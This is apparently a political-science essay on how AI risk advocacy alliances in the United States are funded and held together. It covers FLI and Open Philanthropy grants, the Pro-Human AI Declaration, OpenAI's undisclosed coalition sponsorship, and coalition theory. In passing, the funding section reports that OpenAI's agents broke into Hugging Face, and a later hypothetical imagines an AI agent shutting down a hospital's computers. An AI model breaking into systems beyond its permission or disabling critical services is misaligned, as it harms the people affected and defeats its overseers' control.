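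Under President Joe Biden, American AI policy was split between a camp that wanted minimal regulation and one that wanted stricter controls. The first largely got its way. Some states have since passed their own laws on the most powerful ("frontier") models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. New York's legislature passed one such law in June 2025, and California's governor signed another that September.

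AI risk policy is still a nascent subsystem, or close to one, by the three signs that Ingold and colleagues use. The issue is new to politics, most governments have adopted no law on frontier AI or only their first, and Washington and the states disagree about who should regulate. Many participants long predate the issue. A teachers' union or a church has settled views about work or family, but it may have held a view on superhuman AI for only a year or two.

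### Who pays whom

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, distributes Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's money and is one of the main funders of work on AI risk. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a $36 million grant supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Stan estimates the field's next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and ties it to two AI companies' stock-market listings. If that is right, the budgets of some groups that want to slow AI companies down will rise and fall with those companies' share prices.

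Open Philanthropy's table of AI risk grants includes $1,610,178 in general support for SeedAI, $500,000 to Speculative Technologies for leadership training and $37,000 to SecureBio for AI benchmarks. These grants pay for research, policy work and training. None goes to a child-safety, labour, faith or civil-rights group.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, pays such groups openly. In 2025 it ran a programme of up to $5 million to involve particular sections of society in AI policy. FLI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* justifies the programme on the grounds that the debate had become "something of a closed shop" for executives, policymakers and think tanks, and that lawmakers underestimated how worried their voters were.

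The programme's projects include work with unions in Germany and Greece, a campaign called "Building Parent Power for AI Safety", a map of Buddhist groups that might take up the subject, and networks of students and workers in fields that AI is disrupting. FLI expected to give each project $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years. It committed to only the first year, and later payments depended on satisfactory progress, which gave grantees a reason to keep FLI satisfied.

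FLI also told applicants that it was unlikely to support projects that dismissed the risks of powerful AI. That rule is sensible given FLI's aims, but it means that FLI and its grantees agree partly because of how FLI chose them.

FLI publishes pages for several of its grants. The largest to an allied group is $550,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" (Future of Life Institute, *Institute for Family Studies*, 2026). FLI also lists $174,000 to the Faith Matters Foundation for "Organized Intelligence", which gathers Latter-day Saint views on AI (Future of Life Institute, *Faith Matters Foundation*, 2026), and $242,981 to the Institute for Security and Technology (Future of Life Institute, *Institute for Security and Technology*, 2025). The Institute for Security and Technology credits FLI's programme with supporting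 its work with the group AI and Faith, which prepares religious leaders to speak about AI.

The three grants add up to $966,981. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists $200,000 to a group that campaigns to stop people building more powerful systems until they know how to keep them safe. FLI has therefore given the Institute for Family Studies almost three times as much as an organisation that shares its main concern.

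Other foundations fund a different set of groups through Humanity AI, a joint initiative to which they have committed $500 million. According to the MacArthur Foundation, its priorities include labour, culture and security, with driverless cars and automated lending decisions as examples of security problems. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists grants of $500,000 each to the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour, climate and government; the Center for Democracy and Technology, for work on civil rights and civil liberties; and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. The MacArthur Foundation has also given AI Now $2 million for work on national security and AI.

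| Funder | Recipient or project | Kind of ally | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Institute for Family Studies | Family | $550,000 | Funder's page |
| FLI | Institute for Security and Technology, with AI and Faith | Faith | $242,981 | Funder's page |
| FLI | Faith Matters Foundation | Faith | $174,000 | Funder's page |
| FLI | "Building Parent Power for AI Safety" | Child safety | Probably $100,000–500,000 | Funder's page; range for the whole programme |
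| FLI | Work with unions in Germany and Greece | Labour | Probably $100,000–500,000 | Funder's page; range for the whole programme |
| Humanity AI | Center for Democracy and Technology | Civil rights | $500,000 | Funder's page |
| OpenAI | Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | Child safety | $10 million pledged | Press reports; a state filing confirms the sponsorship |

### The ban on state AI laws

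In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The AI Now Institute says the vote followed a public outcry. The opposition was loosely organized and included state attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors and left-wing critics of the industry. Much of it needed no outside funding, because state officials have their own staff and budgets.

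Conservatives who defend the states' authority and progressives who want tougher consumer protection could agree that Congress should leave states free to act. Which level of government should have authority is a policy core question, so they agreed on more than a detail, but they still disagreed at the deep core about what government is for. Fewer senators agreed with the campaigners than the margin suggests, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clear the measure would fail.

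According to CSIS, President Donald Trump signed an order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome ones. After the Senate vote, AI Now and other groups issued a joint statement opposing what the industry wanted from Trump's AI plan.

The other side has more money. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm. The group was spending on at least 48 congressional races. But in October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the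 group had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and that pro-safety committees had become a major source of campaign money.

A material coalition can lose its donors too. Reuters cites a New York Times report that the Brockmans withdrew a pledge of another $25 million. They might have changed their minds about the policy or decided that the donation was bad for OpenAI's reputation.

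### From a statement to a lawsuit

In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI that would outperform people at virtually every task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Signing takes minutes and commits nobody to working together, so the statement is evidence of a shared demand but hardly any of coordination.

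In January 2026 FLI brought together about 90 political, religious and union figures at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an extract from a report in The Verge, reports that guests learned who else was coming only when they walked in. FLI had chosen them, so they had not chosen one another as allies. Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), a web page for the meeting, credits FLI with writing the preamble to the text.

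The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), with 33 principles on human control, concentrated power, family and childhood, personal liberty, and the responsibility of companies. It repeats the October statement's demand and adds others, such as legal liability for developers and limits on chatbots that foster emotional attachment in children. The organisations behind it include the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and many AI safety groups.

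In FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) says that members wrote the declaration at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. That suggests more joint work than signing a circulated letter. But the published preamble opens with the same words as the one FLI wrote, so at least some of the members' shared language came from FLI, which convened them.

FLI also funded some of the endorsers. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists the Institute for Family Studies project and Organized Intelligence among its 2025 awards, which predate the meeting. The declaration lists Faith Matters and Organized Intelligence as separate organisations, though FLI funded both through one grant. The individual grant pages are dated 17 July 2026, four months after the declaration. FLI may have announced the grants elsewhere earlier, but the March declaration did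 not identify which endorsers FLI was funding.

Money probably doesn't explain the whole list. The American unions on it get most of their money from members' dues, and FLI's labour grants appear to fund work with unions, mostly abroad, rather than the unions themselves. The Institute for Family Studies had also published similar views earlier. In January 2025 it sponsored an initiative whose founding statement, according to Catholic News Agency, warned that new technology could make the family "functionally and biologically unnecessary". The grant probably paid for more of the work it already wanted to do.

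The Pro-Human AI Coalition grew out of this network and now has a chief executive, an executive director and more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its co-founders include FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty, which also backed the declaration. It works on policy, campaign messages and alternative AI technology. Its description of its members mentions technology, philanthropy, advocacy, policy and research. These categories could include unions and churches, but the description doesn't name either.

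The second is a lawsuit that four groups filed later in 2026, asking a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies from developing and releasing new models. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* names the groups as Public Citizen, a consumer group; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns on child safety; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. All but the Irreplaceable Education Fund, which belongs to a campaign that began only in August, had endorsed the declaration in March. Suing together is strong coordination, and the three endorsers did it within months of signing. The declaration may have brought them together, or they may have signed it and sued because they already agreed.

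### Family groups on their own

Conservative family groups have also formed an alliance, the Alliance for a Better Future, without the AI safety organisations. The Institute for Family Studies' *Pro-family coalition launches to shield children from AI dangers* (2026) names five of its nine members: the institute itself, the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Heritage Foundation and American Principles Project. The alliance wants state and national laws to protect children from AI, and it planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026.

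Of these five, only the Institute for Family Studies endorsed FLI's declaration. The others share its worry about children but may have stayed out partly because the declaration's endorsers include people they usually campaign against. The Family Policy Alliance promises a "God-fearing, pro-family" approach to AI and counts "gender confusion" among the harms that AI spreads to adolescents, a view many of the progressive endorsers would reject. An eight-figure budget also lets these groups campaign on AI without FLI, whoever their own donors are.

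### OpenAI and the child-safety coalition

OpenAI has also paid for an alliance, with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. At the end of 2025 the two had rival ballot measures in California on chatbots and children. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had earlier fought a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, and that the governor vetoed it in October 2025.

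On 9 January 2026 they merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) presented it as the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. The act would require companies to check users' ages, give parents controls, and prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependence or simulating romance with children.

Other child-safety groups opposed the measure, and in March EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined them in asking OpenAI to withdraw it. They objected that its protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that it let the companies responsible for harm write their own rules. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations among teenagers.

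OpenAI and Common Sense Media also backed a bill, and a group called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition sought endorsements for it. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form its representative signed for California's campaign finance regulator on 8 January, gives the coalition's name with the words "sponsored by OpenAI".

The rest depends on press reports. Gizmodo, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and that neither the coalition's website nor its messages to advocacy groups mentioned the company. According to Futurism, organisers at several child-safety non-profits told the Standard that the news had blindsided them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites the Wall Street Journal for the amount. At least two members left, according to *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*.

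OpenAI's partnership with Common Sense Media had been public since January, so a careful recipient could have made the connection. But a small charity emailed about protecting children has little reason to search campaign finance records, and leaving out the sponsor's name made it easier to recruit groups that might otherwise have refused.

The groups that left objected to who was behind the proposals, which they had endorsed and presumably liked. The proposals themselves hadn't changed. A funder's identity can therefore drive members away from a coalition as well as attract them. This fits the belief account if those groups' policy core included the belief that companies should not write the rules that govern them. The departures don't test the money account, because a group that received no money from the coalition had none to lose by leaving.

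### Where the members agree

The table sorts the main kinds of members in these alliances by their published positions. Each row is a simplification, and individual organisations will differ from it.

| Kind of member | Deep core | Policy core: the main harm | What they want most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk groups (FLI, PauseAI) | Technology should benefit humanity as a whole | People lose control of superhuman AI | No superintelligence until it is safe |
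| Family and faith groups (Institute for Family Studies, Family Policy Alliance) | Family and religion are the basis of a good society | AI replaces relationships and corrupts children | Legal protection for children and parents |
| Unions (American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA) | Workers deserve security and a say | AI replaces workers, and a few firms keep the gains | Democratic control over changes to work |
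| Consumer groups (Public Citizen) | Government should restrain corporate power | Companies release products they know are unsafe | Regulation and legal liability |
| Child-safety groups (Heat Initiative) | Children's welfare comes before profit | Chatbots harm children | Company liability and limits on design |

The deep core differences are large, and the declaration mostly leaves them out. It includes a principle that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly", which a union could read as support for higher wages and a conservative as support for small businesses. It mentions neither wages nor collective bargaining. It protects religious practice and free speech by name but doesn't mention racial discrimination or bias, which civil-rights groups have long raised as concerns about automated decisions.

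The list of endorsers has a similar gap, with neither the NAACP nor any of the three Humanity AI grantees named above on it. Civil-rights and accountability groups have their own funders, and family and faith groups have FLI, so the split between the two networks could come from money. It could equally come from beliefs, because an organisation that worries about biased lending decisions may see a campaign about superhuman AI as a distraction. Researchers couldn't tell which from signatures alone, because the groups with different funders also have different beliefs.

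The members share the policy core beliefs that AI companies are moving too fast, that people must stay in control, and that voluntary promises are not enough. They differ over which harm is most serious. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies discussed AI companions, self-harm, sexualised chatbots and smartphones in schools.

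The proposed ban on superintelligence is the closest thing the alliance has to a policy core policy preference. It concerns the whole subsystem, but it has divided people for only a short time, and it probably matters much more to FLI than to a teachers' union. The union gives up little by endorsing it while no legislature is about to vote on it.

The ban's popularity also makes shared support for it weaker evidence of a bond between coalition members. Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters, found 69% in favour of the ban and 9% against. True support may be lower, because FLI commissioned the poll to promote the declaration and one of its main questions contrasted a long list of attractive protections with a policy of moving fast. Even so, the ban resembles the uncontroversial statements in Karimo and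 colleagues' climate study. Agreement on a question that divides the field, such as whether Congress should override state laws, would be better evidence.

Disagreements over secondary beliefs have already appeared. Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but noted that its provisions on liability and competition needed more work. Legislators have struggled with similar details. CSIS found that New York and California both removed a requirement for outside evaluations of AI models from their bills before they became law, while Illinois kept one. An off-switch is one of the declaration's principles, but none of the newer bills CSIS compared has the shutdown requirement that helped make an earlier California bill controversial.

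The AI risk groups have taken up their allies' concerns. In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with FLI on harm from AI companions. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that more than 60 online creators launched Team Human in October to campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down, and that the campaign points to the effects on children and to mass surveillance. Working with family groups may have persuaded the risk groups that these harms matter more than they had thought. The risk groups may also have noticed that voters respond to these issues. Their budgets over the next few years would be better evidence of their priorities than their slogans.

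### Critics of the money, and the replies

The Trump administration and its allies have attacked the funders more than the alliances. Their target is effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and time where they will do the most good and that counts AI risk among its priorities. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes the presidential adviser David Sacks, who says that groups tied to the movement form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for regulation. It also quotes a White House memo that accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to some effective altruists' concern for animal welfare.

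The memo's line is politically shrewd because it attacks a real difference in deep core beliefs. Someone who weighs the suffering of all creatures equally and a Christian who puts the family first could both want to regulate AI, and the memo encourages the Christian to question the other's loyalties. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports the opposing view that the attack distracts from growing public concern about AI.

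*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, makes the most detailed accusation. In July 2026 some 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter. The article traces their leaders and donors to effective altruism through past jobs, political donations and accounts on the movement's online forum, names FLI among Encode's funders, and concludes that the campaign was premeditated.

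Some of this is careless. The Stanford Review writes that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, currently leads FLI, but FLI's press release names Aguirre as its president and chief executive. The larger weakness is that people with similar beliefs tend to have worked in the same places, given to the same candidates and joined the same forums. Those connections are evidence of a coalition in Sabatier's sense, but they don't show that the money made anybody say something they didn't believe. Showing that would require evidence that a group changed what it said or did after its grant arrived, which is what Francis looked for in the NAACP's minutes.

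Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* raises a fairer complaint about Irreplaceable, the campaign that the lawsuit's fourth plaintiff belongs to. Irreplaceable pays protest organisers $2,000 a week, and one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, but it doesn't name its donors. Paying organisers is ordinary, and FLI asked its applicants to do so. But when a campaign keeps its donors secret, its allies can't judge whom they depend on. The child-safety groups in California made the same complaint.

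The defenders whom AFP interviewed mostly answered the charge that effective altruism is a cult. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that people sometimes misinterpret the movement's unusual ideas and that it could explain them better. Others said that it has no leader and that its members interpret its values differently. These replies don't address whether grants influence what other organisations campaign for. FLI comes closer to addressing this when it states that it has no editorial control over the reporting in an AI industry investigation it funded. The Institute for Security and Technology says its religious project comes from a conviction that society shouldn't decide AI's role without its moral traditions.

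AI safety advocates make the same accusation against the industry. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group that opposes Leading the Future, told Reuters that some executives "pay lip service to regulation" while funding a committee that fights candidates who support it. OpenAI replied that the Brockmans gave the money personally, and Greg Brockman has written that supporting AI doesn't mean opposing regulation.

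Industry money also reaches the pro-regulation side. According to The Stanford Review, Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a non-profit that provides most of the money for Jobs and Democracy PAC. The four groups are suing Anthropic, among other companies, so a campaign that relied on such money would find it awkward to support the freeze those groups want.

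## What each view predicts for funded AI risk alliances

Most American AI risk alliances date from 2025 or 2026, so it is too early to tell whether their members will stay together for a decade, as Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would expect in a major controversy. It isn't clear that the framework's hypotheses apply to these alliances, because the hypotheses come from mature subsystems. Studies of other issues give some idea of what brings organisations together when an issue is new.

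### What draws organisations together on a new issue

Ingold, Fischer and Cairney (2017), in *Drivers for policy agreement in nascent subsystems*, studied disputes over fracking for gas in the United Kingdom and the Swiss cantons of Neuchâtel and Bern. In 2014 they asked organisations which others they agreed with on fracking regulation, and which they had worked with closely on earlier issues. They used an exponential random graph model to test whether organisations agree because they have similar ideologies, because they follow influential or scientific bodies, or because they already know each other.

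The table gives the factor by which each kind of connection multiplied the odds that one organisation reported agreeing with another.

| Connection | UK (34 organisations) | Neuchâtel (30) | Bern (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had worked together on earlier issues | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Both were left-wing or environmental | 1.5 | 1.6 | No effect |
| Each consultation or working group both took part in | 1.1 | 1.5 | No effect |

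Of these, only earlier cooperation mattered in all three places. In the UK and Bern, but not in Neuchâtel, organisations also tended to agree with influential ones.

This seems to favour the view that cooperation creates shared beliefs, but there are other explanations. Ingold and colleagues inferred ideology from the type of organisation, so a green party and a wildlife charity counted as alike whatever they thought. Such a crude measure makes ideology look less important than it is. Organisations may also have chosen their earlier partners because they agreed with them. Or people may simply assume that an old partner shares their view. This is plausible because when one organisation reported agreeing with another, the other was no more likely than usual to report agreeing with it.

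Environmental organisations agreed with each other in the UK and Neuchâtel, where companies planned to drill, but not in Bern, where there was no project. Ingold and colleagues suggest that opposing a particular project is simpler than agreeing on rules. The same may be true of AI, where groups could unite against a ban on state laws more easily than they could agree on how the government should test a model.

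In 2025, Ingold and colleagues studied coordination in three young Swiss subsystems. They surveyed 22 organisations on fracking, 47 on food waste and 37 on resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. They sorted each set into two groups by policy core beliefs, then again by secondary beliefs, meaning the policy instruments each organisation preferred. The two sortings matched poorly. On fracking, the smaller group by policy core beliefs consisted of six left-wing and environmental organisations, while the smaller group by secondary beliefs consisted of four opponents of a ban, with no organisation in both.

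Ingold and colleagues reported the share of possible ties that existed within and between the groups. Weighting those shares by group size shows how many times more common coordination was between organisations in the same group than in different groups.

| Issue | Groups based on policy core beliefs | Groups based on secondary beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Fracking | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Food waste | 1.2 | 1.2 |
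| Drug resistance | 1.5 | 0.9 |

On this calculation, organisations with similar policy core beliefs coordinated somewhat more in all three cases. Ingold and colleagues concluded instead that secondary beliefs shaped coordination more strongly, partly because the small groups that opposed particular instruments had so many ties with each other. The four opponents of a fracking ban had seven of the 12 possible ties (58%), and the five organisations that opposed market measures against drug resistance had seven of 20. With numbers this small, the safest conclusion is that shared beliefs of either kind explain only a little of who works with whom on a new issue.

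In the conference draft *New issues on the agenda*, Ingold, Wiget and colleagues (2023) distinguish issues that an existing subsystem absorbs from those that create a new one. They expect clearer beliefs and more predictable alliances in the first case. A child-safety group may treat chatbots as part of the older dispute about children and social media, in which it has known its allies and opponents for years. There is no comparable older dispute about superintelligence. In an AI risk alliance, the child-safety group may therefore have settled beliefs and loyalties while a partner focused on superintelligence is still forming them.

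Deciding which situation applies takes judgement. The 2023 draft classes fracking in Neuchâtel as an issue that a mature subsystem absorbed, while the 2025 study classes it as a nascent subsystem.

### AI entered politics without settled sides

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how American state legislatures first dealt with AI. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 legislators and received 129 replies from 44 states. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern and would not be easy to address. The parties differed more on what to do, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation.

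Jacobson and colleagues also examined the debates over four sets of AI rules that states had enacted. They found no settled coalitions, no agreed definition of the problem and no obvious institution to handle it. Campaigners could therefore try to place an AI bill in whichever existing policy field suited them. Jacobson and colleagues call this *subsystem shopping*. In 2021 Colorado legislators treated a bill on AI in insurance pricing as a familiar contest between business and civil rights groups, and voted along party lines. A year later, a Colorado bill on facial recognition covered schools as well as police, and more Republicans supported it.

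Some of the early agreement may have been shallow. In 2019 both parties in Illinois backed a law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race. Jacobson and colleagues think the first vote may have been a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats saw a first step and Republicans saw a light rule that might head off stricter ones.

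Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The survey also came before ChatGPT made the subject familiar to most voters. Even so, the Illinois case suggests a problem for studying funded alliances. Two groups that ally early may not know how much they disagree. If they split when a detailed bill appears, neither has necessarily changed its beliefs, and a grant lost at about the same time may have had little to do with the split.

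### One alliance and four events

In an invented example, a foundation that worries about people losing control of AI gives a child-safety charity $400,000 a year, a fifth of the charity's budget. The two groups campaign together for a state bill that would make companies liable when chatbots harm children and require outside tests of the most capable models. The charity cares most about liability and the foundation about testing. Both believe that AI companies shouldn't police themselves.

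All the predictions in the table are inferences from the three accounts. Sabatier, Schlager and the others did not make forecasts about AI alliances.

| Event | If shared beliefs hold the alliance together | If money does | If cooperation creates shared beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant ends | Joint planning shrinks, but each still supports the other's position | The charity stops working on testing unless somebody else pays or it needs something from the foundation | The charity keeps supporting testing if they worked together for long enough |
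| The bill passes | They defend the law together, and stay allies if they share wider aims | The charity stays as long as the grant continues, even with little left to do | They choose a new aim, perhaps one that neither had at first |
| An AI disaster or a change of government | The alliance holds if the event fits what both already believe | The alliance changes if the event gives the charity new money or puts its access to officials at risk | Long-standing partners interpret the event in similar ways |
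| An AI company offers the charity more money | The charity refuses if accepting would compromise its policy core | The charity accepts if it would end up better off | A long partnership makes refusal more likely; if the charity accepts, its views drift towards the company's |

When the grant ends, the charity will probably go on asking for liability whatever held the alliance together, so the best thing to watch is outside testing, the part of the bill it cares about less. If it keeps asking legislators for outside tests when nobody pays it to, money is a poor explanation for the alliance. A researcher would need to know the charity's position before the grant to tell whether it always believed in testing or came to believe in it through working with the foundation.

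Passing the bill wouldn't end the dispute, since companies could challenge the law in court or ask Congress to override it. If shared beliefs hold the alliance together, its members would still have the same opponents and the same reason to cooperate. The view that money holds it together is easiest to test if the foundation keeps funding the members after the bill passes. A charity that keeps attending meetings but proposes nothing, and sends more junior staff each time, is probably there for the grant.

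The effect of a disaster would depend on what kind it was. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the foundation would see a loss of control, while the charity might see another company that released a product without checking it. A shared view that the company should have checked its product could bring them closer. If chatbots contributed to several teenagers' deaths, donors might give the charity an extra $2 million. The foundation's share of the charity's income would fall from 20% to 10%, so the charity could more easily afford to leave, though on the belief account it would have no reason to.

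A change of government could divide the charity and the foundation without changing what either thinks about AI. If the new governor treats AI safety as the other party's cause and the charity needs votes from both parties, it might avoid appearing with the foundation. That would fit the broader money account, in which organisations depend on access as well as grants. If the two groups instead moved their campaign to the courts together, the belief account would look stronger.

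A charity's response to a company's funding offer can be misleading evidence of whether it is motivated by money or belief. Suppose a company offers $800,000 a year, but accepting would mean losing the foundation's $400,000 and another $500,000 a year from donors who would stop giving in protest. The charity would be $100,000 a year worse off, so even one that cared only about money would refuse. Accepting wouldn't prove that it had no convictions either, because its leaders might think that a weaker law with the company's support would protect more children than a stronger one that failed. Better evidence would be whether the charity's position on liability changes in the following years and whether the offer came with conditions.

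### Why each forecast could be wrong

The belief account's forecast depends on the charity having policy core beliefs about AI, and it may have none yet. Ingold and colleagues found that beliefs about the new Swiss issues fitted together poorly, and a children's charity could have signed a statement about model testing without giving the subject much thought. A defender could reply that the charity is applying old, firm beliefs about companies and children to a new product. This would explain why it supports liability, but not why it would campaign for tests designed to prevent a loss of control.

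Supporters of the money account can explain almost any result if they choose the relevant resource afterwards. If the charity stays when the grant ends, they can say it needed the foundation's technical staff. If it turns down a company's offer, they can say it was protecting its reputation. Both might be true, but a forecast is useful only if somebody lists the relevant resources in advance. Some endorsements of the Pro-Human AI Declaration are also difficult to explain this way, particularly those from American unions funded by members' dues.

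The main difficulty for the view that cooperation creates beliefs is that beliefs may not change before the grant ends, or at all. In the tropical forest study, partners had little detectable effect on each other's views in Brazil, where the issue was already divisive. American AI policy has become more partisan since the legislators' survey, so Brazil may be the better guide. But organisations that have only just begun to think about AI may be easier to persuade than those that have spent years defending a position.

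### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

The foundation and the charity could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking less of each other. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that researchers who focus on AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who focus on much more advanced AI should cooperate on particular policies and leave their deeper disagreements unsettled. They borrowed the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement* from constitutional law, where it means an agreement on a practical decision between people who don't agree on the theory behind it. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

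Stix and Maas think such an agreement is suitable when a disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and action is urgently needed. Their candidates include norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and limits on military AI. People who fear a flood of machine-written misinformation and people who fear the open development of far more powerful systems could both want researchers to be more careful about what they publish.

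Idaho's 2019 law on *pretrial risk assessment*, software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, shows how this can work. As Jacobson and colleagues describe it, the bill was drafted with help from a trade group for bail insurance companies, which lose business when courts release people without bail. An early version would have required proof that the software was free of bias, but legislators disagreed about whether bias was a problem. The sponsor dropped that requirement and kept public access to the documents behind the software. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union made some sceptical legislators more interested by describing a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in health care for the poor. The bill passed unanimously.

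Nobody had to decide whether the bail system was fair. But a law can pass without creating a coalition, and the bail companies and the civil liberties group had little reason to work together afterwards.

Under the framework, how long a narrow agreement lasts should depend on which tier of belief the policy belongs to. Allies who share a policy core policy preference face the same opponents in one fight after another, and their leaders commit themselves in public, which makes it harder to change sides. Opposition to Congress overriding state AI laws could hold allies together in this way. A secondary preference, such as a rule that chatbots must regularly remind children that they aren't human, gives allies much less to do together. Their reason for cooperating ends once the legislature accepts or rejects the rule, and before then either ally can give up the rule in exchange for something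 it values more.

This expectation is hard to apply to AI. Few choices about AI have divided people for long enough to count as policy core policy preferences, and the same policy can be central for one ally and minor for another. Suppose legislators offer to pass the liability part of the invented bill if its supporters drop the tests. The charity would get what it cares about most, and if testing is a secondary matter for it, the framework predicts that it would take the deal. Evidence from young Swiss subsystems also supports the framework less on this point, since organisations that shared views on instruments sometimes coordinated closely.

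Stix and Maas acknowledge drawbacks to agreements that leave the reasons unstated. Such an agreement may break down without warning, because nobody knows which future question will expose the disagreement. It may also end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. And if the allies agree only on vague principles, such as that companies should develop AI responsibly, they suppress their differences without producing a policy. Stix and Maas recommend keeping agreements close to concrete policies. The foundation and the charity could go further and list, before the campaign starts, the amendments that would make each of them withdraw. The list might be awkward to write, but it would do less damage than finding out during a vote.

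### What a funder could check

A funder can use the checks in this table to learn what holds its alliance together before any of the four events happens. The checks follow from the three accounts, but nobody has tested whether, used together, they forecast which alliances last.

| What to check | Before the grant | After the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | What did the group say in testimony and publications before it knew about the money? | What does it tell other audiences now? |
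| Unpaid cooperation | Which partners has it worked with at its own expense? | Whom does it still consult or help a year later, and five years later? |
| Other income | How much of its budget would the grant provide? | Who replaced the money, and did its priorities change? |
| Conflicts of interest | Has it ever turned down money or a favourable deal to keep a position? | What did it do when its own interests and its ally's diverged? |

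Comparing a charity's positions before and after a grant can help distinguish the accounts. If the charity supported outside testing before it met the foundation and still does after the grant ends, shared belief is the simplest explanation. If it began to support testing during the grant and continued after the funding ended, working together may have changed its mind, although news about AI could have done the same. If it supported testing only while the foundation was paying, money is the likely explanation.

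If the charity supported testing before and during the grant but fell silent afterwards, it may still support testing. The grant may have paid the only person there who understood the subject. The funder could ask whether the charity would sign a letter on testing written by someone else, since signing takes almost no staff time.

Each sign is only moderate evidence. Suppose the foundation thinks the charity is equally likely to be in the alliance for its beliefs or for the money. It then learns that the charity paid to send staff to a hearing on model testing before the two met. If 60% of belief-driven groups and 20% of money-driven groups would do that, the odds in favour of belief rise to three to one, or 75%. Later the charity turns down a company's offer that would have left it better off. If 80% of belief-driven groups and 40% of money-driven groups would refuse, the odds double to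 six to one, or about 86%.

These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two signs are independent, which they may not be. A charity with large reserves can send staff to hearings and turn down money, whatever it believes. And if the offer would have left the charity worse off, nearly every group would refuse it, so the refusal would hardly change the odds.

Groups can also learn what a funder is looking for. A grantee that hopes for a renewal has a reason to work for free, praise its partners and describe the offers it has refused. Its behavior before it first heard from the funder is harder to fake, and so is its behavior after it learns that it will get no more money. A funder that has decided to leave a field could pay an outside researcher to contact former grantees over several years, and promise not to look at their individual answers.

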